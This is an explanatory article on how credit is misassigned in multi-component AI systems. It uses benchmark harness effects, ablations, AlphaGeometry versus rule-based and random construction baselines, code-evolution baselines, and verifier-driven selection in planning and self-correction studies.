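# Which component solved the task? Hidden helpers and misplaced credit in multi-model AI systems

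## What it means to say that one component solved the task

Many results in artificial intelligence are reported under the name of a single model, although several models or ordinary programs worked together to produce them. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in text and writes text in reply. Developers often connect it to search tools, to programs that check its output, or to other models that plan for it or advise it. They then test the combined system on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, and list the score in a table beside one model's name. Measuring how much that model contributed to the score requires separate experiments.

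Suppose a small, cheap language model has to answer a set of exam questions. A larger, more expensive model first reads each question and writes a note of advice. The small model then reads the question and the note and writes the final answer. This is a *pipeline*, an arrangement in which two or more components pass work to one another to complete a task. If the result appears under the small model's name, the small model is the *credited model*. Every other component is a *helper*, whether it is a model, a program or a simulated person.

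The larger model is the obvious helper here, but the pipeline also needs a program to carry the note across, cut it if it is too long, and decide when an answer is final. This program is the *harness*, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines as the system around a model that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where information is stored and when the work stops. The pipeline might also include a *verifier*, which accepts or rejects candidate answers, such as a script that redoes the arithmetic and sends wrong sums back. A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer.

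Changing the harness, the program around a model, can change scores more than changing the model does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects results on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair tasks. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% under one shared harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% under a different harness, Claude Code. That gain is about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models. The size of the effect depends on the model. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.698 and 0.923 across four harnesses, while GLM-5.1's score varied by at most 0.009.

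Developers know that these scores measure more than the model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was its newest coding model, Anthropic wrote that the original SWE-bench tests an entire "agent", meaning a model plus the software around it. A later Anthropic guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, also says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The joint score is the right number for someone who will use exactly that agent. It misleads readers who treat it as a property of the model and expect it to hold with other helpers, or with none.

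### Four questions inside "who solved it?"

Asking who solved a task runs together four questions, and one component can get a yes on some of them and a no on the rest:

- Can the component do the task alone?
- Does the pipeline fail without it?
- Would a trivial substitute do as well?
- Did the decisive information come from it?

Whether a component can do the task alone is a matter for a *solo baseline*: the score of that component working by itself on the same tasks. The solo run should also get a fair budget, since a team of models usually makes more calls than one model does. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) held the total number of calls equal on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. A tuned team of planner, executor and critic beat the untuned agent by 0.112. A single agent, tuned by the same evolutionary method, beat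 it by 0.097. The team's advantage over the tuned single agent was therefore 0.015, well within chance (p = 0.80), and anyone who had compared the team only with the untuned agent would have credited teamwork with what tuning did. (Some tasks defeat every component alone and yield only to the combination. Solo baselines of zero all round do not help to divide the credit there.)

An *ablation* tests whether the pipeline fails without a component. The experimenter removes or neutralizes the component and measures the change in the score. Something must replace the component so that the rest of the pipeline can run, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, audited a pipeline that flags suspicious Bitcoin transactions and fixed the replacements in advance. When switched off, a language model acting as judge abstains,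 a checking gate lets everything through, and a rule never fires.

Ablation is misleading when either of two components would have been enough to solve the task. If one is removed, the other still produces the answer, so neither seems to contribute. Chaughule and colleagues handle such cases with a measure from the theory of causation called the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other components that would have to change before this one made a difference. A component that decides the outcome by itself has *k* = 0 and responsibility 1. When two components each suffice, each has responsibility 1/2. In a vote of eleven to nil, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

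The opposite mistake is also possible, because a component can be indispensable and still do only trivial work. For example, a second model might put answers into the only format the harness accepts. Removing that model would drop the score to zero, even though a ten-line script could do its job. An experimenter can detect this with a *replacement test*, which swaps one component for a weaker, stronger or trivial one and keeps the rest of the pipeline fixed.

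*Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of eight agents that interviews a user and turns a rough request into a detailed prompt. All four people who tried it got more complete prompts. But Sankar and colleagues ran neither kind of test, so they do not know what would have happened if they had disabled the agent that gathers background knowledge (an ablation) or used a fixed form of 18 questions in place of the agent that conducts the interview (a replacement test). They write that claims should be limited to the pipeline as a whole until someone runs those tests. That seems right, and it also applies to many systems whose developers are less frank about it.

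Where the decisive information came from is harder to read off a score. If the larger model's note says "the answer is 1848" and the small model writes 1848, the small model fails alone and succeeds with the note. It would show the same pattern if the note explained a method and the small model did the work. To tell these apart, someone has to read the messages, or tamper with them and see what follows. Chaughule and colleagues tampered. They gave the judge in their Bitcoin pipeline identical evidence twice, once with a risk score of 0.10 and once with 0.90. Under the pipeline's own prompt, the verdict on real transactions followed the score every time, with each of the four language models they tried as judge. The judge was passing on a number that an upstream detector would normally supply. (That need not be foolish, since the transaction features were anonymous and nearly unreadable.)

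### An invented example: 20, 70 and 72

In a made-up example with 100 exam questions, the small model alone gets 20% right, its larger adviser alone gets 70%, and the pipeline gets 72%.

A report that gives only the 20 and the 72 shows a gain of 52 points, and its readers will probably conclude that good advice made a small model more than three times as capable. The 70 shows that the larger model could have scored nearly as high without the small model. The pipeline scored only 2 points higher than the larger model alone. With 100 questions, even that difference may be luck, because the standard error of a 70% score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points.

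The 52 is still correct, and it is the relevant figure for deciding whether to give the small model an adviser, while the 2 is the relevant figure for deciding whether to keep the small model at all. It is misleading to report the first comparison in a way that invites readers to infer the second.

Ablation gives the same two numbers. Removing the helper lowers the score by 52 points, and letting the helper answer directly lowers it by 2. These add up to 54, leaving 18 of the 72 points unexplained. Suppose the pipeline is right exactly when at least one of the two models would have been right alone. Then there are 20 + 70 − 72 = 18 questions that each model could answer alone, so removing either model doesn't change the result on them. Any method that divides up all 72 points needs a rule for assigning these 18. One such method is the Shapley value, which averages a component's contribution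 over every order in which the components could be added.

Replacement tests would show more precisely what each component contributes. One test replaces the small model with a script that copies the last line of the note. If the script scores 70, the small model was contributing almost nothing beyond copying. Another test keeps the small model but replaces every note with a stock phrase such as "check your work". If the score drops back to about 20, the improvement came from the content of the notes. If it drops only to 45, about half of the improvement came from receiving any note at all, regardless of its content.

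*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes the two comparisons as *augmentation*, when a human-AI pair beats the human alone, and *synergy*, when it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, the pairs on average beat the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations and fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The pair did 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone. The same set-up with pictures of birds gave 81% for people, 73% for the AI and 90% together, so synergy does occur. Vaccaro and colleagues also grant that augmentation is the sensible measure where law or safety forbids leaving the task to the AI.

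The stricter standard also applies to teams made up only of models. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found that teams that held discussions scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower, in relative terms, than their best member.

A real case similar to the invented one came out differently. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports a test on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the larger Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor. The report does not give a score for Opus alone, but Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gives 83.73% for its best single-agent configuration. The settings of the two tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide. Opus's advice evidently did not give Haiku all of Opus's ability. The pair looks like a compromise between price and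 quality, which is how Anthropic presents it. Anthropic recommends that developers using the larger Sonnet model as executor test Sonnet alone, the pair, and Opus alone.

### How credit goes astray

*Answer leakage* occurs when a helper gives the credited model the answer, or information that model was supposed to find for itself. It is the most direct way for a helper's work to be credited to another model. It can happen in tests of customer-service agents, where a second model plays the customer. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept one agent fixed and changed only the simulated customer, and the agent's average score ranged from .644 to .796. The simulated customers' most frequent fault was disclosing information too early. This fault shifted the agent's score by only .04, so it explains little of the range and is hard to detect from the score.

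A helper can also select among a model's guesses. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and a verifier that accepts every right answer and no wrong ones checks ten independent tries. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The model itself hasn't improved; the gain comes from making more tries and having the verifier discard the wrong answers. The size of the gain depends on how much the guesses vary. If the 20% means that the model always solves the same fifth of the questions, extra tries add nothing. For some tasks, selection can be the entire skill. OCR-APT, a published system for detecting computer intrusions, uses a graph-based detector to pick out suspicious activity and a language model to write the attack report. Chaughule and colleagues gave the language-model stage 26 candidates, 18 of them harmless, and it reported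 all 26 as attacks. In their version, then, only the detector distinguished attacks from harmless activity. They replaced the original language model with a small local one, so the result may not hold for the system as published.

The harness may also supply structure or search. It may break a problem into steps, track what is known and work through the options, leaving the model little to decide. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) describes a Battleship player built this way. The harness estimates where the ships are, evaluates possible moves and chooses when to ask questions, all without calling a language model. Only the last layer can call one, to revise a plan when a confidence check permits it.

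Finally, a helper may answer in the model's place. In the Bitcoin pipeline, a fixed rule flags any transaction linked to a wallet with a risk score of at least 0.90, whatever the language model's verdict. An analyst would naturally think the model decides, because it reads the evidence, gives a verdict and cites regulations. Across 120 cases the pipeline flagged a transaction with probability 0.587, and Chaughule and colleagues attribute 0.554 of that, about 94%, to the rule. They attribute 0.119 to the model, all of it from false alarms on lawful transactions, and −0.087 to the gate that checks the model's citations, because it cancelled most of those false alarms.

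None of these routes requires anyone to intend to deceive. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic in public. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that the horse was responding to involuntary movements its trainer did not know he was making. Software can also mislead people by accident. In the first runs of the Bitcoin audit, nobody had set how much text the judge could take in, and the server cut its prompts short without warning. When Chaughule and colleagues recreated the fault with a short limit, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of cases. The pipeline still flagged transactions because the wallet rule did not depend on the judge.

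## Mathematical search: AlphaGeometry and evolved programs

In the Bitcoin pipeline, a fixed rule was responsible for most of what readers would credit to the language model. AlphaGeometry, a geometry prover from Google DeepMind, divides the work differently. Its language model has one narrow job, and other researchers have tried several ways of doing without it. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils.

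### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

AlphaGeometry has two main components, which take turns. The *symbolic engine* is an ordinary program that contains rules of geometry. It starts from the facts given in the problem, applies every rule that fits, adds the results to its list of facts, and repeats until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new. It also does algebra on angles, lengths and ratios. For example, it deduces *b* = *d* from *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, since 2*b* and 2*d* both equal *a* + *c*.

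The engine can deduce facts only about points already in the figure, and many olympiad proofs need an extra one, such as a midpoint or the intersection of two lines. There are infinitely many candidates. When the engine can't complete the proof, the language model proposes a point, and the engine starts again with the enlarged figure. The loop runs for up to 16 rounds and keeps up to 512 alternative sets of points at a time.

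This language model has only 151 million parameters and is not a chatbot. Trinh and colleagues trained it from scratch on 100 million theorems and proofs that the engine had produced from random figures. About 9 million of those proofs used extra points. The engine therefore influenced the language model's suggestions through the training data, before the two were run together on a test problem.

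Google DeepMind's guide to the code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, includes the log of a run on the classic theorem that a triangle's three altitudes meet at one point. An altitude is a line through a corner, perpendicular to the opposite side. In triangle ABC, let D be the point where the altitudes from B and C cross. Then BD is perpendicular to AC, and CD is perpendicular to AB. The task is to prove that AD is perpendicular to BC.

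1. The engine runs, exhausts its rules within a few hundredths of a second, and fails.
2. The language model proposes two possible extra points. The one it scores higher is E, the point where BD meets AC.
3. The engine runs again with E in the figure and finds a proof in nine steps.

The proof goes roughly like this. Triangles BEA and CED both have a right angle at E, and the angles at A and D are equal, so the triangles are similar and EB/EC = EA/ED. This ratio makes triangles BEC and AED similar as well, so angle EBC equals angle EAD. BC is therefore turned from BE by the same angle as AD is from AE, and since BE and AE are perpendicular, so are BC and AD.

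The language model's only task here was to suggest points, and it suggested E. The engine contributed all nine steps, but it had already failed without E.

### Taking the language model out

Without the language model, AlphaGeometry is just the engine, which solves 14 of the 30 problems. The language model adds 11, bringing the total to 25. Because the engine always runs first, the language model was not used on the 14 problems the engine could solve alone.

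The engine was partly new too. Its older rule-based part solves 7 problems, and the algebra that Trinh and colleagues added raises the total to 14. A layer-by-layer ablation therefore credits 7 problems to the old rules, 7 to the algebra and 11 to the language model.

Trinh and colleagues also tested replacements for AlphaGeometry's language model. When GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model, suggested the points, the system solved 15 problems. GPT-4 solved none when it had to write whole proofs by itself. With hand-written rules for adding points, the system solved 18, running 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing time. As of January 2024, the trained language model therefore looked hard to replace.

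The language model's contribution was also fairly robust. The system still solved 21 problems when the model was trained on a fifth of the data, and it solved the same number with the fully trained model when the search was narrowed from 512 alternatives to 8.

### Wu's method

Wu's method, which Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, needs no extra points. It gives every point coordinates, turns the hypotheses and the conclusion into polynomial equations, and eliminates variables until it can check whether the conclusion follows. It doesn't produce a proof that people can easily read.

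The altitude theorem shows why algebra can bypass the difficulty. Put B at (0, 0), C at (*c*, 0), A at (*p*, *q*) and D at (*x*, *y*). Two lines are perpendicular when a certain sum of products is zero, so the hypotheses become:

- BD perpendicular to AC: *x*(*c* − *p*) − *qy* = 0
- CD perpendicular to AB: *p*(*x* − *c*) + *qy* = 0

Adding the two equations gives *c*(*x* − *p*) = 0, which is the condition for AD to be perpendicular to BC, and the algebra never uses the point E. Olympiad problems lead to far larger polynomials, and when the method fails, it is usually because the computer runs out of memory.

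Trinh and colleagues had included Wu's method as a baseline and reported that it solved 10 problems, with a limit of 48 hours per problem. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* and found that it solved 15, although they could translate only 26 of the 30 problems into the format their software required. Wu's method solved 14 of those 15 within five seconds each.

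They then ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, without a language model, and counted a problem as solved if either succeeded. This combination solved 21 problems on a laptop with five minutes per problem. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had missed, so Wu's method and the full system together solved 27. IMO silver medallists average 22.9 on these problems and gold medallists 25.9.

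Wu's method adds 7 problems to the engine's 14. AlphaGeometry missed two of those 7, so the other five must be among the 11 for which it needed its language model. The same language model therefore adds 11 problems to the engine alone, but only 6 to the engine combined with Wu's method, raising that total from 21 to 27.

### HAGeo: choosing points without a neural network

By December 2025, a system with no neural network had overtaken AlphaGeometry on the 30 problems. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes HAGeo, which keeps AlphaGeometry's loop of engine and extra points but chooses the points by rule. HAGeo computes the figure numerically and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that falls on an existing circle. It picks among such points at random,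 mixes in some arbitrary ones, adds them over six rounds and reruns the engine. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, it solved 28 of the 30.

An IMO gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand. Duan and colleagues had reason to be careful, because they had found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, for the first problem of 2020. One step assumes that three points lie on a line, which nothing earlier in the proof establishes. They therefore count AlphaGeometry's score as 24. Deduction steps are the engine's work, so the mistake belongs to the component that was supposed to guarantee correctness. (The olympiad coach who graded proofs for the original AlphaGeometry paper had looked at those for 2000 and 2015.)

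The control condition in HAGeo casts the most doubt of any of its results on the language model's contribution. Duan and colleagues also tried adding points purely at random, and this did about as well as AlphaGeometry's trained model. It solved 25 problems in the first version of their paper and 24 in the conference version (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

But the comparison changes two components at once. HAGeo has its own engine, which takes 1.75 seconds on average, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's, and can also recognise when two differently named points are the same point. Random guessing solves more problems when the engine checks guesses this quickly. A fair comparison therefore uses only the versions that share HAGeo's engine. That engine solves 15 problems without extra points, 24 with random points and 28 with chosen points. Random points were therefore enough for 9 of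 the 13 additional problems, and the other 4 required better-chosen ones.

Thirty problems is a small sample, so Duan and colleagues assembled a harder set of 409. HAGeo's engine solved 103 alone, 204 with random points and 263 with chosen points, at 2,048 attempts each. Choosing the points carefully helped more here than on the olympiad set. AlphaGeometry solved 177, but it ran on its own slower engine, and its search had to be narrowed to 16 alternatives to fit the time limit. In the original tests, it solved four fewer olympiad problems when its search was narrowed to 8, so the 177 probably understates what it could do with its full resources.

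### AlphaGeometry2: a better model and a faster engine

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2 still uses language models, now based on Gemini, but it also has a rewritten engine, a richer language for stating problems, and several parallel searches that share proven facts. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that it solved all 30 problems in the original set. On a larger set of 50, which covers all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024, it solved 42, while its predecessor solved 27.

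The new engine is more than 300 times faster. On 25 problems that it cannot solve alone, it exhausts its rules in 3.4 seconds on average, compared with nearly 20 minutes for the old one. Alone, however, it solves only 15 of the 30 problems, one more than the old engine, and 16 of the 50, two more than before. These results don't establish that the faster engine contributed only one or two problems and the better language model the rest.

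Much of what the new engine can do helps only when something suggests points to it. It is faster, so it can check many more suggestions in the same time. It can also handle "double points", meaning two names for one point. Suppose the task is to show that X, where lines *a* and *b* meet, lies on a certain circle. If a direct proof is hard, it can be easier to define X′ as a point where *a* meets the circle, prove that X′ also lies on *b*, and conclude that X and X′ are the same. The language model has to suggest X′, and the engine has to accept that two named points may coincide. The old engine could not do this, so it could not have used the suggestion, and the new engine would never receive the suggestion without a language model. Because such a proof needs both components, credit for it does not divide into a model's part and an engine's part.

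Chervonyi and colleagues do not report a test of the old language model with the new engine, which would help separate the model's contribution from the engine's. They do report how the score on the 50 problems grew as one new language model trained. After 250 training steps, the system solved 27 problems, as many as the full original AlphaGeometry. With full training it solved 38, and combining several models and searches raised the score to 42. The engine alone solved 16, so the model added 11 problems after 250 steps and another 11 by the end of its training.

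Part of AlphaGeometry2's advance over the original system comes from its broader problem language rather than from better proof search. The new language can state 88% of the olympiad geometry problems, up from 66%. AlphaGeometry scored zero on problems its language could not state. The set of 30 avoids this issue because the old language could state all of them. A single AlphaGeometry2 search solved 28 of those 30.

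The results on the 30 problems, arranged by engine and by source of extra points, leave many gaps:

| Source of extra points | AlphaGeometry's engine | HAGeo's engine | AlphaGeometry2's engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Random choice | – | 24 | – |
| Hand-written rules (a different set for each engine) | 18 | 28 | – |
| GPT-4 | 15 | – | – |
| Trained language model, one search | 25 (24 with the faulty proof removed) | – | 28 |
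| Several trained models and searches | – | – | 30 |

Testing AlphaGeometry's language model on HAGeo's engine, and random points on AlphaGeometry's engine, would be especially useful. Together, these two missing tests would show how much of the apparent equality between trained and random suggestions comes from HAGeo's speed.

### Replaceable is different from idle

A component is *idle* in a run if the run would have succeeded or failed just the same with nothing in its place. It is *replaceable* on a test set if some substitute would do as well there. HAGeo's score of 28 is evidence that AlphaGeometry's language model is replaceable, but it doesn't prove that the model was idle in every run.

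The language model was idle on the 14 problems that the engine solved by itself. On the other 11 (or perhaps 10, depending on how the faulty proof came about), the engine got stuck, the language model supplied points, and the engine then reached the goal. The altitude run followed the same sequence on a smaller scale. One of HAGeo's arbitrary extra points might also have landed on E, but in that run E came from the language model.

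The language model was nevertheless replaceable on this test set. The ablation, in which the score fell from 25 to 14, could not have ruled this out because it removed the model without substituting anything. The tests that replaced the model with GPT-4 or hand-written rules were better evidence, but a failed replacement shows only that the substitute tried was inadequate. The 2024 rules were fixed recipes, such as adding a particular midpoint whenever two others were present, and they solved 18 problems. HAGeo's rules look for coincidences in the actual figure, and with a faster engine they solved 28. Retesting alone raised the score for Wu's method from 10 to 15.

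Whether a component can be replaced also depends on the problems. Duan and colleagues rate the 30 olympiad problems at an average difficulty of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, with 21 below 3. Among the 22 hardest problems in their own set, HAGeo solved one with 2,048 attempts and two with 8,192. AlphaGeometry solved none, so the hardest problems provide little evidence about either approach.

HAGeo's result is a reasonable argument for leaving out the neural network if the goal is a geometry prover that needs little compute. AlphaGeometry is still relevant to whether a language model can learn to invent useful constructions, because its model learned from random figures, whereas people who knew olympiad geometry wrote HAGeo's rules. Part of the credit that HAGeo's result takes away from the neural network therefore belongs to those people.

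### Evolved programs

The language model has a different role in *code evolution*. It writes a program, a script runs and scores the program, and a controlling procedure chooses which earlier programs to show the model for its next attempt. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, improved several mathematical bounds this way. The controlling procedure can be elaborate, with separate populations of programs and rules for balancing quality against variety. The name "evolution" refers to this procedure, so readers will naturally assume that it produces the results.

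Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested that supposition by replacing the controlling procedure with two simpler ones. The first baseline asks the language model for many programs independently and keeps the best, which is pure selection by a verifier. The second, *sequential conditioned sampling*, works in generations, each time showing the model a few randomly chosen programs from the previous generation that ran without error, whatever their scores. Neither baseline uses the central idea of evolution, which is to prefer better programs as parents.

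They compared the baselines with published systems in four domains. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, which is closed-source. AIDE is built for machine-learning competitions.

| Domain | Limit for each method | Compared with | Independent sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 problems | 6 of 9 |
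| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 competitions | 6 of 10 |
| Heuristics for optimization problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 problems | 8 of 10 |
| Agent scaffolds for contest mathematics | about 50 to 90 evaluations | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | no clear difference from ShinkaEvolve | – |

At least one baseline was competitive in every domain, but the simplest, independent sampling, did badly in the machine-learning competitions. Both baselines also needed an extra step there to debug programs, since first attempts almost never ran. Some feedback evidently matters for that kind of work.

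The scaffold experiment showed another way to misplace credit. A *scaffold* here is a program that calls a small language model several times to answer a question. Each search method designed many scaffolds, chose the one that scored best on questions from a 2024 contest, and tried it on the 2025 contest. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every search method, but by only about 5% for a hand-made scaffold that asked the model the same question several times and took the most common answer. The hand-made scaffold also beat all the others on the 2025 questions. The 2024 contest had so few questions that the searches had mostly picked scaffolds that had scored well by luck. When Gideoni and colleagues re-evaluated the most promising scaffolds more often before choosing, independent sampling found one about as good as a vote among ten answers.

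The material that people supplied before the search began did change the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes the best known result and advice on where to put large and small circles. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the task. Three runs are very few, but the effect is large enough to make any comparison between systems with different prompts suspect. Both baselines did worse with the standard prompt than with the plain one, perhaps because its writers had tailored it to ShinkaEvolve's usual mistakes.

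The comparison on mathematical bounds also has weaknesses. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. On one problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, the simple baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, both well short of the 593 that AlphaEvolve had found. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge to start from, so the gap doesn't show that its evolutionary procedure was better. Gideoni and colleagues do cite later work on formal proofs in which a very simple pipeline stayed competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

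Their clearest evidence concerns the *search space*, the set of solutions that a program is allowed to return. One of the nine problems asks for a function that makes a constant as small as possible. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with functions built from the first four terms of a series. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3521 within that format. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines now reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The new format improved the bound about twenty times as much as the search had. When Gideoni and colleagues made the space smaller by capping the size of the circles in the packing problem, all three methods stopped at the same worse value, 2.514. In each case people had set the limit, and none of the methods could change it.

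## Planning with an external verifier: when selection produces the gain

In the code-evolution experiments, the simplest baseline generated many programs with a language model and used a script to keep the best. Planning is a cleaner test of this setup because a program can determine with certainty whether a plan works. A planning task has a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions, each with conditions that must be met before it can be taken. In Blocksworld, a common test, a hand moves blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. A checking program goes through the plan step by step and rejects it if an action's conditions aren't met or the plan doesn't reach the goal.

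Many systems put such a program in a *generate-test-critique loop*. A language model proposes a plan, a verifier tests it, and if the plan fails, the model receives a critique and tries again. After the first guess, the loop has three separable parts: accepting or rejecting the plan, writing the critique, and using the critique to make a better plan. Only the last requires the model's guesses to improve. A loop that only accepts or rejects plans can still raise the score a great deal, because each additional guess is another chance to produce a correct plan.

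### The arithmetic of selection

If each independent guess is right with probability *p*, then *k* guesses are all wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Using a sound verifier that also accepts every right answer therefore yields a right answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 15, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, although the guesser hasn't improved, as in the earlier example of ten tries.

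The formula assumes the same chance of success on every task. Suppose instead that the guesser has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate on a single guess is still 10%, but 15 guesses now solve only about 48% of the tasks. So the formula, applied to an average score, gives an upper limit on what plain repetition can achieve.

An unsound verifier lowers the limit further. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that when a system keeps guessing until the verifier accepts an answer, its accuracy in the long run approaches the verifier's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right. For example, the same guesser, which is right 10% of the time, could be paired with a verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 guesses, the verifier accepts about 8 right ones and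 9 wrong ones, so the final answer is right about 47% of the time, however long the loop runs.

### GPT-4 as its own judge

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) is the most thorough analysis of the loop. It tested GPT-4, then a leading model, on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24 (for example, 1 × 1 × 4 × 6). Graph coloring means giving each point in a network a color so that no two linked points match. The other two were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and objects.

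In one condition, GPT-4 judged and criticized its own answers, in separate queries, for up to 15 rounds. In others, a sound program judged the answers and gave GPT-4 either the first error or only the fact that the answer was wrong. In a further condition, GPT-4 received no critique. It was given the identical question up to 15 times, with no record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer. The last column below applies the selection formula to the single-guess score.

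| Task | One guess | GPT-4 judges itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program names first error | Same question 15 times | Limit for 15 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 54% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 93% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | over 99% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 46% |

Self-judging lowered the score on three of the four tasks, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its judgment, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. It judged 72% of the 500 proposed colorings correctly, but rejecting every coloring would have scored 76%, because 382 of them were wrong. In ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only about 15% of correct plans, and self-judging helped.

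The sound verifier raised scores on every task, but on three of them it made little difference how much feedback GPT-4 received, or whether it received any. With 25 tries instead of 15, repeating the prompt without feedback reached 42%, 44%, 72% and 14%, ahead of every feedback condition except in Blocksworld. It also cost less to run, because the prompts did not fill up with old attempts. Without a verifier, taking the most common of 15 answers did about as well as a single guess. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier.

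Blocksworld is an exception. Naming the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 68% for repetition, and a 19-point gap on 100 problems is unlikely to be luck. So GPT-4 could use a good critique of an ordinary Blocksworld plan. The repetition scores also fall far below the formula's limits, especially in graph coloring, which means GPT-4 kept failing on the same problems.

### When the answer key does the selecting

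A verifier for the Game of 24 needs only arithmetic, so anyone solving the puzzle could use one. For a school word problem, a simple program usually can't tell whether 18 is the right number of dollars unless it already has the correct answer.

Some early demonstrations of self-correction used the true answer to decide when to stop. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced the gains of two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, to this practice. The model reviewed and revised its answer only if the answer was wrong, so it had no chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

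They then ran the same kind of loop with and without the answer key, for up to two rounds of correction. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 started at 75.8%. Its score rose to 89.7% when the key was used to stop the loop and fell to 41.8% when the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. On school mathematics, GPT-4 started at 95.5% and reached 97.5% with the key, but dropped to 89.0% without it.

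This leaks the answer gradually, since each round tells the model whether its last answer was right. Stechly and colleagues observe that even a very simple program can solve a multiple-choice question with *n* options after *n* − 1 rejections, by never repeating an answer. The answer key can legitimately be used to measure how much a perfect judge would help, and several later studies report it under the name "oracle" for that purpose, but it is a mistake to credit the result to self-correction.

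Huang and colleagues found a second case of misplaced credit in a writing task where the model had to use 20 to 30 given concepts. Self-correction had appeared to raise the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%, but the gain came from a clearer instruction. In the feedback step, the model was asked which concepts were missing, while the original request had not clearly said that the text must include them all. Once they put that requirement in the first request, a newer model covered 81.8% of the concepts before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

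### LLM-Modulo: an open division of labor

If the verifier produces much of the gain, designers can build the system around it and say so. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that language models could neither plan nor check plans by themselves, but were valuable as "approximate knowledge sources" and generators of candidate plans. They proposed *LLM-Modulo*, in which a language model proposes plans and a set of critics checks each one. *Hard critics* test correctness, such as whether every action is possible or a trip stays within budget. *Soft critics* judge qualities such as style, and may themselves be language models. The system returns a plan only if all the hard critics accept it.

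The guarantee comes entirely from the hard critics, and it covers only the rules they apply. If those rules describe the world wrongly, a plan can pass and still fail in practice. The system still depends on the language model to find a plan, because the verifier can only check plans that have been proposed.

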